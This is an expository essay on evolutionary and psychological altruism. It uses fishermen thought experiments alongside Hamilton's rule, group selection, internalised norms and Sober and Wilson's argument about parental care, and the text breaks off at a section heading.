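# Natural selection and concern for others: terminal altruism or conditional cooperation

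## The two meanings of altruism and the test that separates motives

In everyday speech, altruism means helping someone for that person's own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* (2016) gives this as the normal use and notes a looser one, which covers any behaviour that benefits others, whatever the motive, such as a mother bear's defence of her cubs.

Helping others is a puzzle for biology because natural selection spreads heritable traits whose bearers leave more offspring, and helping usually requires the helper to give something up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys. A monkey that calls out when it sees a predator draws attention to itself, while a silent monkey nearby gets the warning without that risk, so silence should spread. Biologists' explanations of why helping evolved anyway include kinship,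 competition between groups, returned favours and reputation. These explain why the behaviour exists, but not what the helper wants. It may care about the recipient, or it may have a disposition that benefits it only while others can reward, watch or punish it.

Three fishermen, Ames, Burke and Cole, each have a good day and leave part of their catch with a household that caught nothing, in full view of the village. Their behavior looks the same to anyone watching, but their motives differ. Ames wants the household to eat. Burke gives because he has worked out that a man who keeps everything gets no help in his own bad weeks. Cole leaves a basket at that door because his father did, and has never thought about why.

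If the three land at night, when nobody can find out what they caught, Ames still leaves fish because the household is still hungry. (He might not if his own children were starving, since a person can care about others and also about himself.) Burke takes the whole catch home. Cole leaves his basket as usual, and would keep leaving it even if the household had more fish than it could eat. Secrecy therefore distinguishes Burke from the other two, but telling Ames from Cole requires a change in what the household needs.

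The test can also be run without darkness. Enforcement depends on the chance that others detect a defection and the loss they can then impose, and Burke's reason to share disappears if either falls to zero. If he owned every boat on the coast, he could keep his fish in broad daylight because no one could punish him. An early version of the test appears in the second book of Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon tells of a ring that makes its wearer invisible and claims that a just man who wore it would steal like anyone else.

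### Fitness and motive

Biologists call a behaviour altruistic when it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another organism's, whatever the motive. Fitness here is roughly the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave. Sterile worker ants, which spend their lives tending the queen's offspring, are about as altruistic as an organism can be in this sense. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson call this evolutionary altruism, to distinguish it from the kind that moral philosophers argue about.

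Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, uses a variant definition, which requires that the behaviour lower the actor's inclusive fitness and raise another's. Inclusive fitness also counts the actor's effect on relatives, who share many of its genes, so it measures roughly how many copies of those genes will exist in later generations. A worker ant that helps enough sisters into the world is an altruist by individual fitness but may not be one by inclusive fitness. Stich prefers his definition because he goes on to discuss parental care, and the definition makes it easy to see that such care raises no question about whether evolutionary altruism exists. Sober and Wilson keep to individual fitness, and "evolutionary altruism" has that meaning from here on.

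Psychological altruism concerns only motive. A behaviour is altruistic in this sense when it comes from an ultimate desire for another's well-being, or "terminal concern", meaning a desire that serves no further goal. The term also names the doctrine that some behaviour does come from terminal concern.

Neither kind of altruism entails the other. Biologists use "behaviour" broadly enough to include what plants do, and Stich (2016) points out in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* that a petunia could therefore be an evolutionary altruist, even though a petunia has no mind and cannot want anything for anyone. Conversely, a mother who wants her child to thrive for the child's own sake has an altruistic motive, but her care typically increases her own fitness, so it is not altruism in the biological sense.

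People who confuse the two meanings tend to become cynical. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed", a line that is memorable partly because it shifts from one meaning to the other. A disposition may have spread because of its evolutionary benefit, but this does not show that people who have it seek that benefit. The mother's love would still be love for the child even if it spread for that reason.

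### Ultimate and instrumental desires

The key word is "ultimate", which philosophers explain through an account of practical reasoning in which a desire and a belief together cause a new desire. In Stich's example, a man wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is a certain café, so he comes to want to go there. He believes that the way there starts with the lift, so he comes to want to take the lift. Eventually the chain reaches something he can simply do, such as pressing a button, and he does it.

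The desires that this process forms or sustains are instrumental, because the agent has them only as a means to satisfying some other desire. Not all desires can be instrumental, or the chain would run back forever or go round in a circle. So the agent must also have desires that this process neither forms nor sustains, and these are his ultimate desires.

Ames and Burke both want the household to have fish, so asking whether they "want to help" doesn't distinguish their motives. Ames wants them to have it for its own sake. Burke's desire depends on his desire for security and his belief about how the village treats misers. If he lost that belief, he would no longer want to help.

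Psychological egoism is the view that everyone is like Burke and has only self-interested ultimate desires. Egoists accept that people want good things for others, but deny that anyone wants them as an end in itself. Hedonism, the narrowest version, includes only two ultimate desires, for pleasure and for avoiding pain. Wider versions add survival, wealth, power and prestige. Psychological altruism is the weaker claim that some ultimate desires are not self-interested. It allows for many that are, which is why Sober and Wilson also call it motivational pluralism. Pluralism is therefore compatible with any number of selfish acts, while one clear case of terminal concern would refute egoism.

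How much an agent cares is a separate matter. Sober and Wilson divide pluralists into those who put themselves first when interests clash and those who put the other person first. In *Altruism*, a review of their book, Sesardic (1999) thinks this distinction makes no real difference. He might play tennis when he could be volunteering at his daughter's school, but drop the tennis at once if the school had an emergency, so which kind of pluralist he is depends on the stakes. That seems right. If Ames keeps his fish on one lean night, this shows that his concern has limits, but not that his motive was the same as Burke's.

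More seriously, the test cannot tell an altruist from a hedonist. Suppose a fourth fisherman, Dunn, cares only about his own comfort but feels wretched whenever he thinks of hungry neighbours. He too leaves fish at night, because he would feel wretched even if nobody were watching. Secrecy removes punishment by other people but not the punishment an agent inflicts on himself. Psychologists who vary whether anyone will learn of a refusal to help have therefore had to run other experiments to test for guilt and distress. Sober and Wilson also argue on evolutionary grounds that a parent with terminal concern for its children would look after them more reliably than a hedonist like Dunn would.

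For some purposes the difference between Ames and Dunn matters little, since both keep giving when enforcement ends. But Dunn, unlike Ames, would be just as content to take a pill that stopped the wretchedness or to walk home by another road.

Some ultimate desires are neither egoistic nor altruistic. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and the best-known critic of egoism, observed that people who want revenge want someone else to be harmed, and need not want any benefit for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* adds the desires to do one's moral duty and to obey God's commandments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives Bernard Williams's example of a madman whose ultimate desire is that a chimpanzees' tea party be held in the cathedral, and who might provide for it in his will. If anyone has ultimate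 desires like these, egoism is false, but that does not show that anyone is altruistic.

Duty is the important motive in practice. A man who leaves fish because he thinks it is his duty, and who wants to do his duty for its own sake, passes the test in the dark even if he doesn't care about the household. What he does for the household then depends on what he thinks his duty is.

### Motive and conduct

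Whether an agent's motive is terminal and whether it helps everyone or only those who cooperate are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur. Discussions of cooperation often merge the two questions, treating "really cares" and "helps unconditionally" as one property, and "is in it for himself" and "helps only those who help back" as another.

| | Helps whatever the partner does | Helps only partners who cooperate |
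|---|---|---|
| **Terminal concern** | A parent comforts a screaming infant who can give nothing back | A soldier wants his comrades to do well for their own sake, and stops caring about one who betrays them |
| **Instrumental desire** | A believer gives to every beggar because she thinks that God will punish her if she doesn't | A trader does a favour for someone who will then be obliged to return it |

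The soldier is adapted from *The Ways of Altruism* (Piccinini and Schulz, 2018), which describes how military training and combat instil genuine care for comrades. People misread his case most often, because his help is conditional and so he looks like the trader. But his condition concerns what his comrade has done, not what his comrade can do to him. If the comrade loses both legs and any prospect of returning a favour, the soldier still helps, whereas the trader has no reason to keep helping a partner who has always reciprocated but no longer can.

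"Conditional cooperation" can mean cooperating only with partners who cooperate or cooperating only while defection has consequences. A person can do one without the other. The believer is generous to everyone, but only because of a belief about punishment, so even indiscriminate generosity can be conditional in the second sense.

Cole does not fit in the table because his habit involves no desire about the household. Piccinini and Schulz likewise classify reflexes and fixed action patterns as neither altruistic nor egoistic, because they involve no representation of a goal. For example, a cow's milk-ejection reflex is not an act of kindness, even when it feeds a human family. Piccinini and Schulz also argue that such automatic behaviors should be the default explanation of helping in nature, because they probably evolved before desires did and are easier for evolution to produce.

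### Where a desire comes from

The usual definition of psychological altruism sorts desires by what they are for and ignores how the agent came to have them. Piccinini and Schulz propose sorting them by both.

A desire is egoistically produced, in their terms, if it comes from a mechanism that selection favoured only because it raised its bearer's own reproductive success. Their main example is learning from reward, an ancient mechanism that even sea slugs have. A desire is altruistically produced if selection favoured the mechanism at least partly because it raised the reproductive success of others, as with an innate disposition to want to soothe a crying baby. Desires that arise as by-products, or from mere practice, count as neutral. This yields four kinds of motivation:

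- Classical altruism acts on ultimate desires for another's well-being that have an altruistic or neutral origin.
- Non-classical altruism acts on ultimate desires for another's well-being that have an egoistic origin.
- Impersonal agency acts on desires that concern nobody's well-being, like that of a volunteer who defends his town because he wants adventure.
- Egoism acts on self-interested desires, whatever their origin.

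The soldier is their example of non-classical altruism. His care for his comrades has the same content as a brother's, but he learned it through reward, punishment and the bonding that followed. They expect classical altruism to evolve where helping is reliably adaptive across generations, as it is with needy offspring. They expect the learned kind to evolve where the value of helping varies between generations but is stable within a lifetime, for instance because it depends on whether the local group punishes freeloaders.

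The soldier's concern may still be genuine. The definition in *The Ways of Altruism* mentions only ultimate desires, so it separates the soldier from Burke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the proposal refers to an egoistic "taint" and extends the non-classical category to merely instrumental desires for another's good, which would put the two in the same category.

A selfish origin doesn't make a desire instrumental. Thirst presumably exists because it kept our ancestors alive to reproduce, but a thirsty person wants water. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from William James, in which a steamship burns coal throughout an ocean crossing although burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. The same holds for desires that originate within a person's life. Stich imagines a girl, Emma, who obeys her community's norms because she believes that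 God will punish her otherwise. She later stops believing that God or anyone else will punish her, but finds that she still wants to keep some of the norms. Stich argues that there will be many people like Emma unless the mind tracks the belief behind every desire and deletes the desire when the belief goes. A critic could insist that a desire that began as instrumental always remains so, but Stich replies that both sides of the old debate would call a desire ultimate if the person does not now think that it serves anything else.

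I find that Stich's answer settles the definition and leaves open a practical question, which is whether such a desire lasts.

An ultimate desire can fade. In 1964, Michael Slote described a test implied by the behaviourist learning theories of the day, which was to remove every reward that had ever reinforced a person's concern for others and see whether the concern died out. If it did, he counted it as dependent on selfish drives. Suppose the soldier's affection for his old comrades fades over ten years of civilian life, though he never thought of it as useful to him. Slote's test would class the affection as dependent all along, even though it was ultimate by Stich's test for as long as he had it.

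Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that an egoist could in principle win the argument by showing that concern for other things soon fades once it is no longer connected to our own welfare, but reports that evidence for this has not appeared. Piccinini and Schulz predict the opposite for one case, as a hypothesis to test. They propose that rewarding a desire to help, while strengthening bonds between people who are not kin, should produce helping that continues long after the encouragement stops. This matters for what happens when enforcement ends, because a learned concern might last for a short time without witnesses and then fade.

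### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists usually model the situation in which these differences matter as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or defect. A player receives T (the temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (the reward) for mutual cooperation, P (the punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. The numbers below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and are in units of fitness.

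| Payoff to you | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = 11 | S = 0 |
| **You defect** | T = 20 | P = 5 |

If your partner cooperates, you get 20 by defecting and 11 by cooperating. If your partner defects, you get 5 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. You get more by defecting either way, and so does your partner, so two players who each pursue their own payoff end up with 5 each when they could have had 11 each by cooperating.

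A simpler form uses only two numbers, b and c, with b > c > 0. A cooperator loses c so that the partner gains b, and a defector does nothing. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, so defecting saves you c whatever the partner does. This is a special case. With the numbers in the table, defecting gains you 9 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, so no single c fits both.

All of these are material payoffs, meaning what the interaction adds to a player's fitness or resources. They don't include how the player values the outcome, so cooperation can survive in a single round in two ways. Others can change the material payoffs so that a player expects to lose more than c by defecting, in which case Burke shares his fish. Or the payoffs can stay the same while the player values the partner's gain enough to give up c so that the partner receives b, as Ames does.

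## Selection among relatives and between groups

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the partner does. A gene for cooperating can still spread if cooperators meet one another often enough. If each type met only its own, cooperators would score 11 each and defectors 5. If partners met at random, defectors would do better and eventually replace the cooperators. The tendency to meet one's own type is called assortment, and it arises most often from interactions among relatives.

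### Hamilton's rule

William Hamilton, then a graduate student in London, worked out in the 1960s how much assortment helping requires. Suppose that each animal in a population carries one copy of a gene, and that one version of it, H, makes its carrier help a partner. Helping costs the carrier c offspring and brings the partner b. Each animal may also receive help, depending on whether its partner carries H. The expected number of offspring is then:

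- for a carrier: baseline − c + b × (chance that a carrier's partner has H)
- for a non-carrier: baseline + b × (chance that a non-carrier's partner has H)

Carriers do better when b times the difference between those two chances exceeds c. That difference is the coefficient of relatedness, r, so helping spreads when rb > c.

For relatives, r is the probability, calculated from the family tree, that two animals inherited copies of the same gene from a recent common ancestor. Their versions match if they did; otherwise, the partner's version is a random draw from a population in which some share p carries H. A carrier's partner therefore has H with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a non-carrier's partner with probability (1 − r)p. The difference between these probabilities is r, whether H is rare or common.

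Each of your genes came from one of your parents, and a full sibling had an even chance of getting the same copy from that parent, so r is 1/2. For a first cousin to share the gene, it must have come from your parent on the cousin's side, that parent's sibling must also have it, and the sibling must have passed it on. Each of these has a probability of 1/2, so r is 1/8. If helping a relative leaves you with one fewer offspring, selection favours it only if the help gives a sibling more than two extra offspring, or a cousin more than eight.

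The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Relatedness and altruism*, retells the story that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane reached this result in a London pub in the 1950s, announcing that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. In print, Haldane imagined a gene that makes its bearer jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of dying. The table applies Hamilton's rule to this case.

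| Person rescued | r | Helping spreads when | Copies saved for each copy lost in the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own child or sibling | 1/2 | b > 2c | 5 |
| Grandchild or nephew | 1/4 | b > 4c | 2.5 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | b > 8c | 1.25 |
| First cousin once removed | 1/16 | b > 16c | 0.6 |

Haldane thought that a gene for rescuing drowning children could spread only in small populations, where most of the children rescued would be close relatives of the rescuer. Hamilton showed that such a gene can spread in a population of any size, as long as the benefits go to animals that are more likely than average to carry the gene.

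Shared ancestry is only one way to meet that condition. In the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, one gene gives queens a particular odour and leads workers to decapitate queens that lack the odour. This can work even when the workers and queens are not close relatives. Biologists call it a greenbeard effect, after Richard Dawkins's imaginary gene that gives its bearers green beards and makes them kind to anyone else with one. For reasons like this, Birch treats r, b and c as statistics of a whole population. They can change as the population changes, so the rule gives the current direction of selection but may not predict the eventual outcome.

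He also concludes that if evolutionary altruism seems to spread in a model without any genetic assortment, then either the model contains unnoticed assortment, or the behaviour benefits the actor in the long run, or something other than natural selection is causing the spread.

### Cues in place of calculation

Haldane remarked that on the two occasions when he pulled people out of the water, he had no time for such calculations. Animals don't need to make them. A bird that feeds whatever is in its nest nearly always feeds its own young, so selection can favour this rule. The cuckoo exploits it by laying its eggs in other birds' nests.

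Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, studied how people recognize kin by asking more than 600 people about their siblings. They proposed two cues. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child was not yet born when its older siblings were infants, so it has to rely on how long they lived together.

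The answers closely fitted this account. Among people describing an older sibling, those who had lived with that sibling longer helped more. Among people describing a younger sibling, those who had seen their mother care for that sibling as a baby helped more, with a correlation of 0.32. Time spent living together predicted almost nothing further once the researchers controlled for that cue. Even when people believed that a sibling was adopted or a step-sibling, years spent together predicted how much they helped.

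These correlations come from people's own accounts of their families, and some unmeasured feature of family life could explain them. But Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, found support for both cues in six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. Seeing one's father care for a newborn had no effect. The researchers also cite evidence that unrelated children who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim came to treat one another somewhat like siblings, with less sexual attraction and more altruism.

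Cues can also fail to identify real relatives. *Family ties*, a study of help between households, found that people related through an affair gave each other less aid than other kin. One explanation is that children born of affairs usually grow up apart from their father's family, so neither side gets the normal cues. Another is that the wronged wife discourages her husband and relatives from helping the child.

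The findings on adopted siblings indicate that the desire to help doesn't depend on a belief about genes. If a woman helped her brother in order to spread her genes, she would no longer have that reason after learning that he was adopted. But these siblings knew, or thought they knew, that they shared no parents, and the pattern of helping persisted. The desire could still depend on something else the helper wants, such as her own peace of mind, and the questionnaires could not distinguish Ames from Dunn.

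Kin selection favours a disposition to help people whom cues identify as relatives, and to help them more the closer the cues suggest they are. It can work without enforcement because a relative's offspring may carry the gene for helping, whether or not the relative ever does anything in return. Under Hamilton's rule, a brother who will never learn who paid his debts is as good a recipient as one who keeps track of favours.

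### Parental care

A newborn will not be able to monitor its parents, punish them or return their help for years, yet parents in every human society feed and protect their babies. This is the clearest case of the strong looking after someone who has no power over them.

Caring for a baby does more to spread the parent's genes because the baby is weak. An adult who can find food for three gives up little by feeding an infant who would otherwise die, so c is small and b is very large. But weakness alone does not produce care. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs that the previous males fathered, and the mothers then become fertile again sooner. These cubs are as helpless against the newcomers as they were against their fathers, but they do not carry the newcomers' genes, and they delay the births of cubs that would.

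People can care for children who are not their own for the same reason that a warbler feeds a cuckoo chick. Their feelings respond to a small creature in their keeping, and selection cannot adjust those feelings case by case. Adoptive parents can therefore love a child as their own. Such cues could produce either terminal concern for the child or a strong dislike of hearing it cry. Whether selection would favour one over the other is a separate question.

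Selection favours care that follows b, which is measured in offspring. A child's well-being usually goes along with its chances of growing up and having children, but not always. Biologists use "parental investment" for care that reduces other parts of the parent's fitness, a definition that *When parental care hurts* adopts. The largest of those parts is usually the parent's other children. A parent is equally related to all its children, so r drops out of the comparison, which then depends on whether this child gains more than the others lose. Suppose nursing a sickly infant raises its chance of reaching adulthood from zero to 20% but lowers the next child's chance from 70% to 30%. Selection then favours a parent who gives up on the infant, however much the infant suffers.

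In the 1980s the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson collected anthropologists' reports of infanticide from many societies. The circumstances included a deformed or very ill baby, twins, a birth too soon after the last one, a mother with no man to support her, and a man who doubted that the child was his. These fit a disposition to care that depends on the child's prospects and its relatedness to the person deciding. They also fit desperate people making a choice they hated. A mother who abandons one twin so that the other can live may care terminally about both. Infanticide is compatible with parental love, but it shows that the love parents evolved can stop short of protecting a child when doing so would be a heavy burden.

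Parents and children also disagree about how much siblings should share. Suppose a boy could give up food to his sister, so that he loses c and she gains b. Their mother is equally related to both, so selection on her favours the transfer whenever b > c. The boy is related to himself by 1 and to a full sister by 1/2, so selection on him favours it only when b > 2c, or b > 4c if they have different fathers. When b is 1.5 times c, she will want him to share and he will want to keep the food. The biologist Robert Trivers worked out this conflict in 1974, and Sznycer and colleagues use it to explain why children should not simply take their mother's word about how much their siblings matter.

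Conflict between mother and offspring begins before birth. *Principles of cooperation across systems* describes pregnancy and nursing as transfers that depend mostly on what the offspring needs, but notes that the two still conflict over the amount. A dependant whose carer is much stronger therefore receives roughly what suits the carer's interests across all its dependants. This can be more than a well-loved only child could have taken by force, but it may be nothing for the weaker of two twins in a bad year.

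### Within groups and between them

Parents help children who carry their genes, but soldiers also die for people outside their families. Darwin wondered how this willingness to die could last when the man who has it "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature". He answered in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat most other tribes.

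In the 1960s biologists largely gave up the idea that altruism evolves through competition between groups, because of what Dawkins later called subversion from within. A selfish mutant in a group of altruists gets everyone's help and gives none, so it has more offspring than the altruists, and its descendants take over. Groups usually die out much more slowly than individuals do, so this should happen long before competition between groups can prevent it.

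Sober and Wilson revived group selection with a model in which groups repeatedly dissolve and re-form. Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, describes their simplest example, which has two groups of 100. Everyone starts with an expected 10 offspring, and each altruist gives up 1 so that the other 99 members of its group have 5 more between them.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both together |
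|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists before | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per selfish member | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Altruists after | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

In each group, the selfish members have more offspring than the altruists, so the altruists' share of the group falls. Their share of the whole population still rises, because most altruists are in the group that grows more.

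The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, separates the two effects. With groups of equal size,

Δp = [Cov(W, p) + E(W × Δp within the group)] / average W,

where p is the share of altruists in a group and W is the average number of offspring per member. The first term in the brackets is the covariance, which is positive when groups with more altruists have more offspring. Group 1 is 0.3 below the average share of altruists and 1.2 below the average number of offspring (10.8 against 12). Group 2 is above average by the same amounts. Multiplying the two deviations gives 0.36 for either group, and dividing by 12 gives 0.03. Selection between groups therefore adds 3 percentage points to the altruists' share.

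The second term is the average change inside the groups. The change is 10.8 × −0.0156 in group 1 and 13.2 × −0.0127 in group 2, both about −0.168. Dividing by 12 gives −0.014, so selection within groups removes 1.4 points. Adding the two terms gives the rise of 1.6 points in the table.

The result depends on how unequal the groups are. If both groups had started with 50% altruists, the between-group term would have been zero and the altruists' share would have fallen to 47.8%. If the two groups had stayed apart, selfish members would eventually have taken over each of them. For altruism to last, the groups have to mix and separate again generation after generation, and some process has to keep placing altruists mostly with other altruists.

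Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. In this population, an altruist's groupmates are altruists 67.7% of the time, and a selfish member's groupmates are altruists 32.3% of the time. The difference, about 0.35, is r. With b = 5, rb is 1.77, which exceeds the cost of 1. Altruists therefore have 0.77 more offspring than selfish members on average, which matches the last column of the table.

### The dispute over group selection

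Because the two calculations agree, biologists have argued about whether group selection is anything more than kin selection with r defined more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the newer group selection models are mathematically equivalent to kin selection models in most cases, if not all.

Sober and Wilson think that the group description still captures what causes altruism to spread. Gildenhuys objects that their calculation contains no number for "group fitness", only how many offspring altruists and selfish members have in each group. He also points out that fit organisms produce organisms like themselves, whereas the successful groups in this model break up without producing other successful groups. In his account, the effects of a gene for altruism depend on the other members of the group. The Price equation answers his first objection because it includes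 numbers for groups, 10.8 and 13.2. But these are averages over the members, so they don't show that selection acts on the group, and his second objection still holds for this model.

Philip Kitcher argues in his London Review of Books review of *Unto Others* that the same process can be described in terms of groups, of individuals in good or bad company, or of genes. He thinks that insisting on what is "really" going on is "little more than chest-thumping". That seems the best view of cases in which all the descriptions make the same numerical predictions.

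In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson disputed the usefulness of Hamilton's theory in *Nature*, and 137 biologists signed one of the replies. Woodford (2019) wrote in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that there was still no definite consensus.

The motives that selection favours depend more on how altruists come to be grouped together than on whether the process is called kin selection or group selection. When they are grouped by family, selection favours care for those who seem to be family, and when they are grouped in rival bands, it favours devotion to the band. Genetic differences between human bands are hard to sustain because people marry and move between them. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, report that in existing models altruistic cooperation among non-relatives is stable only in small groups. Many theorists therefore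 turn to culture, because newcomers can adopt local customs, which keeps groups different even when their genes have mixed.

### Goodwill that stops at the boundary

Selection between groups favours helping fellow members because that makes the group do better than others, but it works against giving the same help to everyone. In the two-group example, if the altruists divided their help equally among everyone in both groups, group 2 would make most of the sacrifice but get no more help per head than group 1. The altruists' share would fall from 50% to about 47.9%.

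Selection between groups may favour hostility to outsiders rather than mere indifference. A group can outdo its rivals by growing faster, as in Sober and Wilson's model, where outsiders are only excluded from help, or by raiding them, as in Darwin's account. In 2007 the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated competition through war. Neither altruism towards one's own group nor hostility to others did well alone in their model, but the two could evolve together, because groups with many members who had both traits won wars. The prediction of hostility therefore depends on how often our ancestors' groups fought and how much the winners gained, which archaeologists dispute. The prediction of bias towards one's own group depends on much weaker assumptions.

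Several motives could produce the behaviour these models describe. A villager might care terminally about the other villagers, or might want the village to win without caring much about anyone in it. Or the village could consist mostly of people like Burke, with a few who make sure that everyone shares. Kitcher reports Sober and Wilson's point that making others share evolves more easily than sharing, because it requires less sacrifice, and that once enough people enforce sharing, it is in everyone's interest to share. He also complains that they never answer the obvious egoist objection that a group could look after its members just as well if each one helped only when he expected something back. Between-group selection therefore favours care within the group but doesn't require it. Unlike a village of Burkes, a village whose members have terminal concern would keep sharing if enforcement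 stopped.

### Internalised norms

Groups can also differ in their rules, and a person may follow a rule without caring much about the people it protects. Sociologists say that someone has internalised a norm when following it has become an end in itself. According to *How we learn social norms*, such people follow the norm from their own motive rather than because of surveillance or sanctions, even when others break it.

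Emma had internalised the norms she still wanted to keep after she stopped fearing divine punishment. Stich and the philosopher Chandra Sripada proposed in 2006 that human minds have machinery for producing such desires. One part picks up the norms of the surrounding community, and another creates an ultimate desire to comply with them and to punish people who don't. This desire, like the desire to do one's duty, is neither egoistic nor altruistic, because the agent wants to do what the norm requires, whoever benefits. A man has such a desire if he takes off his hat in church because that is what one does.

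Selection may favour a desire to keep rules for their own sake because people misjudge when breaking them would be to their advantage. Without such mistakes, someone who complied only when it was to their advantage would seem to do better than someone who always complied. Suppose that breaking a rule gains someone 1 when nobody finds out and loses them 20 when somebody does. If they think they are unobserved but are wrong one time in ten, they lose 1.1 on average each time they break it. They would do better if they simply wanted to keep the rule.

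The economist Herbert Gintis proposed another explanation in 2003. Most of what a community teaches its children is useful to them, such as what to eat or how to keep clean, so they benefit on balance from a general readiness to internalize what they are taught, and selection favours that readiness. It also allows altruistic norms, which benefit the group but disadvantage the people who follow them, to spread along with the useful ones, as long as the disadvantage is not too great.

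Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, modelled groups whose members could contribute to a joint effort and could also punish those who didn't. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, rebuilt their simulation with a finer range of norms. Each group had 16 members who played 40 rounds. Members chose what to do by weighing their material payoff against the value a norm placed on cooperating or punishing, and an inherited trait set how much weight each member gave the norm. At the start, almost everyone gave norms very little weight. Groups whose members cooperated more were more likely to replace other groups, and within groups, members with higher payoffs had more offspring. Each simulation ran for 30,000 generations.

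When the norm was mainly about punishing free-riders, the weight members gave to norms typically rose to between 0.2 and 0.4, and more than 80% of members cooperated. When the norm placed a high value on cooperation itself, the weight tended not to rise and cooperation failed. With the highest value on cooperation and a middling value on punishment, only about 3% of members cooperated. This is probably because people who have internalised "punish free-riders" make contributing worthwhile even for neighbours who don't care about the norm, while people who have internalised "contribute" lose out by contributing while their neighbours free-ride.

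Norm-followers in this model did not gain as individuals, so selection within groups always reduced reliance on norms, and only competition between groups could raise it. This result depends partly on how the simulated members choose. They pick the best response to what the others did last time and make no mistakes about their own payoffs, so they cannot save effort or avoid errors by internalising a rule. The model therefore leaves out the individual advantages that the first two answers rely on. Kido and Takezawa also tried starting the population with a fairly strong preference for doing what most others do, assuming it had evolved because copying is useful in general. Conformity then gave a second route to cooperation, but when the preference started near zero, it stayed there.

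So selection can favour an ultimate desire to comply with norms, most easily where the norms require punishment. Who benefits from that desire depends on the norm. In these simulations, the modellers allowed only norms that encourage cooperation and punishment. Real norms have also required people to bind their daughters' feet and to kill men from neighbouring communities, and someone who has internalised such norms will follow them even when nobody is watching.

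A person who has internalised the norm "share your catch" shares without any threat of punishment. A neighbour who shares only because that person would otherwise punish him still needs the threat, and he stops sharing once he becomes too strong to punish.

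## Whether selected parental care is terminal concern

Selection for parental care could have produced a father who feeds his daughter because he loves her, or one who feeds her because he cannot stand to hear her cry. In *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson argue that love is more likely because a loving parent is more dependable. They call their case provisional and conclude only that natural selection "is unlikely to have given us purely egoistic motives".

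The argument runs as follows:

1. Human children need help for many years, and parents who don't give it risk having no grandchildren. Selection has therefore shaped whatever makes parents help.
2. In humans, desires do much of this work. Parents want their children to live rather than die and to be healthy rather than sick.
3. That desire could be ultimate (altruism), or it could serve the parent's own pleasure (hedonism), or a parent could have both motives.
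4. Which design evolves depends on whether ancestral populations contained it, how reliably it produces care, and how much energy it takes to build and run.
5. Altruism was as available as hedonism and costs no more energy.
6. Altruism is more reliable.

So selection is more likely to have produced parents with some terminal concern for their children than parents with none. Sober and Wilson use hedonism as the rival because they think it is the hardest version of egoism to refute.

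They settle both availability and effort by observing that altruistic and hedonistic parents both act on beliefs and desires, and differ only in what they desire. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, gives the example that it should take no more effort to represent "you eat ice cream" than "I eat ice cream". That seems right about effort, but it proves less about availability, because a species capable of a desire may never have had the mutation that produces it. Many mammals that probably can't reason about anyone's welfare become distressed when their young cry, so our ancestors may have had the raw material for hedonistic care first. Nobody has good evidence on this, and the debate has mostly been about reliability.

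### Two hedonist designs

Stich found Sober and Wilson's sketches of the rival designs too brief to compare, so he spelled out each one. Suppose Ames, the fisherman who cares about others, and Dunn, who cares only about his own comfort, each have a daughter with a fever. Dunn might help his daughter either to avoid feeling bad later or to stop feeling bad now.

| | Ames | Dunn, avoiding future pain | Dunn, ending current pain |
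|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | He believes that his daughter needs help | The same belief | The same belief, which makes him feel bad |
| **What he must notice about himself** | Nothing | Nothing | That he feels bad, and that her illness is the reason |
| **Ultimate desire** | To do what helps her most | To have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible | To have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible |
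| **Linking belief** | None | "If I don't do what helps her most, I will feel bad" | "If I feel bad because she needs help, doing what helps her most will stop it" |
| **Result** | He wants to fetch the doctor | He wants to do what helps her most, so he wants to fetch the doctor | He wants to do what helps her most, so he wants to fetch the doctor |

All three men end up wanting to do what helps the girl most. Only for Ames is that desire ultimate.

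Stich words Ames's desire as being about what Ames himself does, which is slightly odd for an altruist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar desire, that I be the one to relieve my friend's suffering, as hard to classify as either self-interested or altruistic. If a neighbour cured the girl while Ames was at sea, Ames would be disappointed if he had wanted only to be her rescuer. He counts as an altruist here on the assumption that he would be delighted.

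### Distress as a link in the chain

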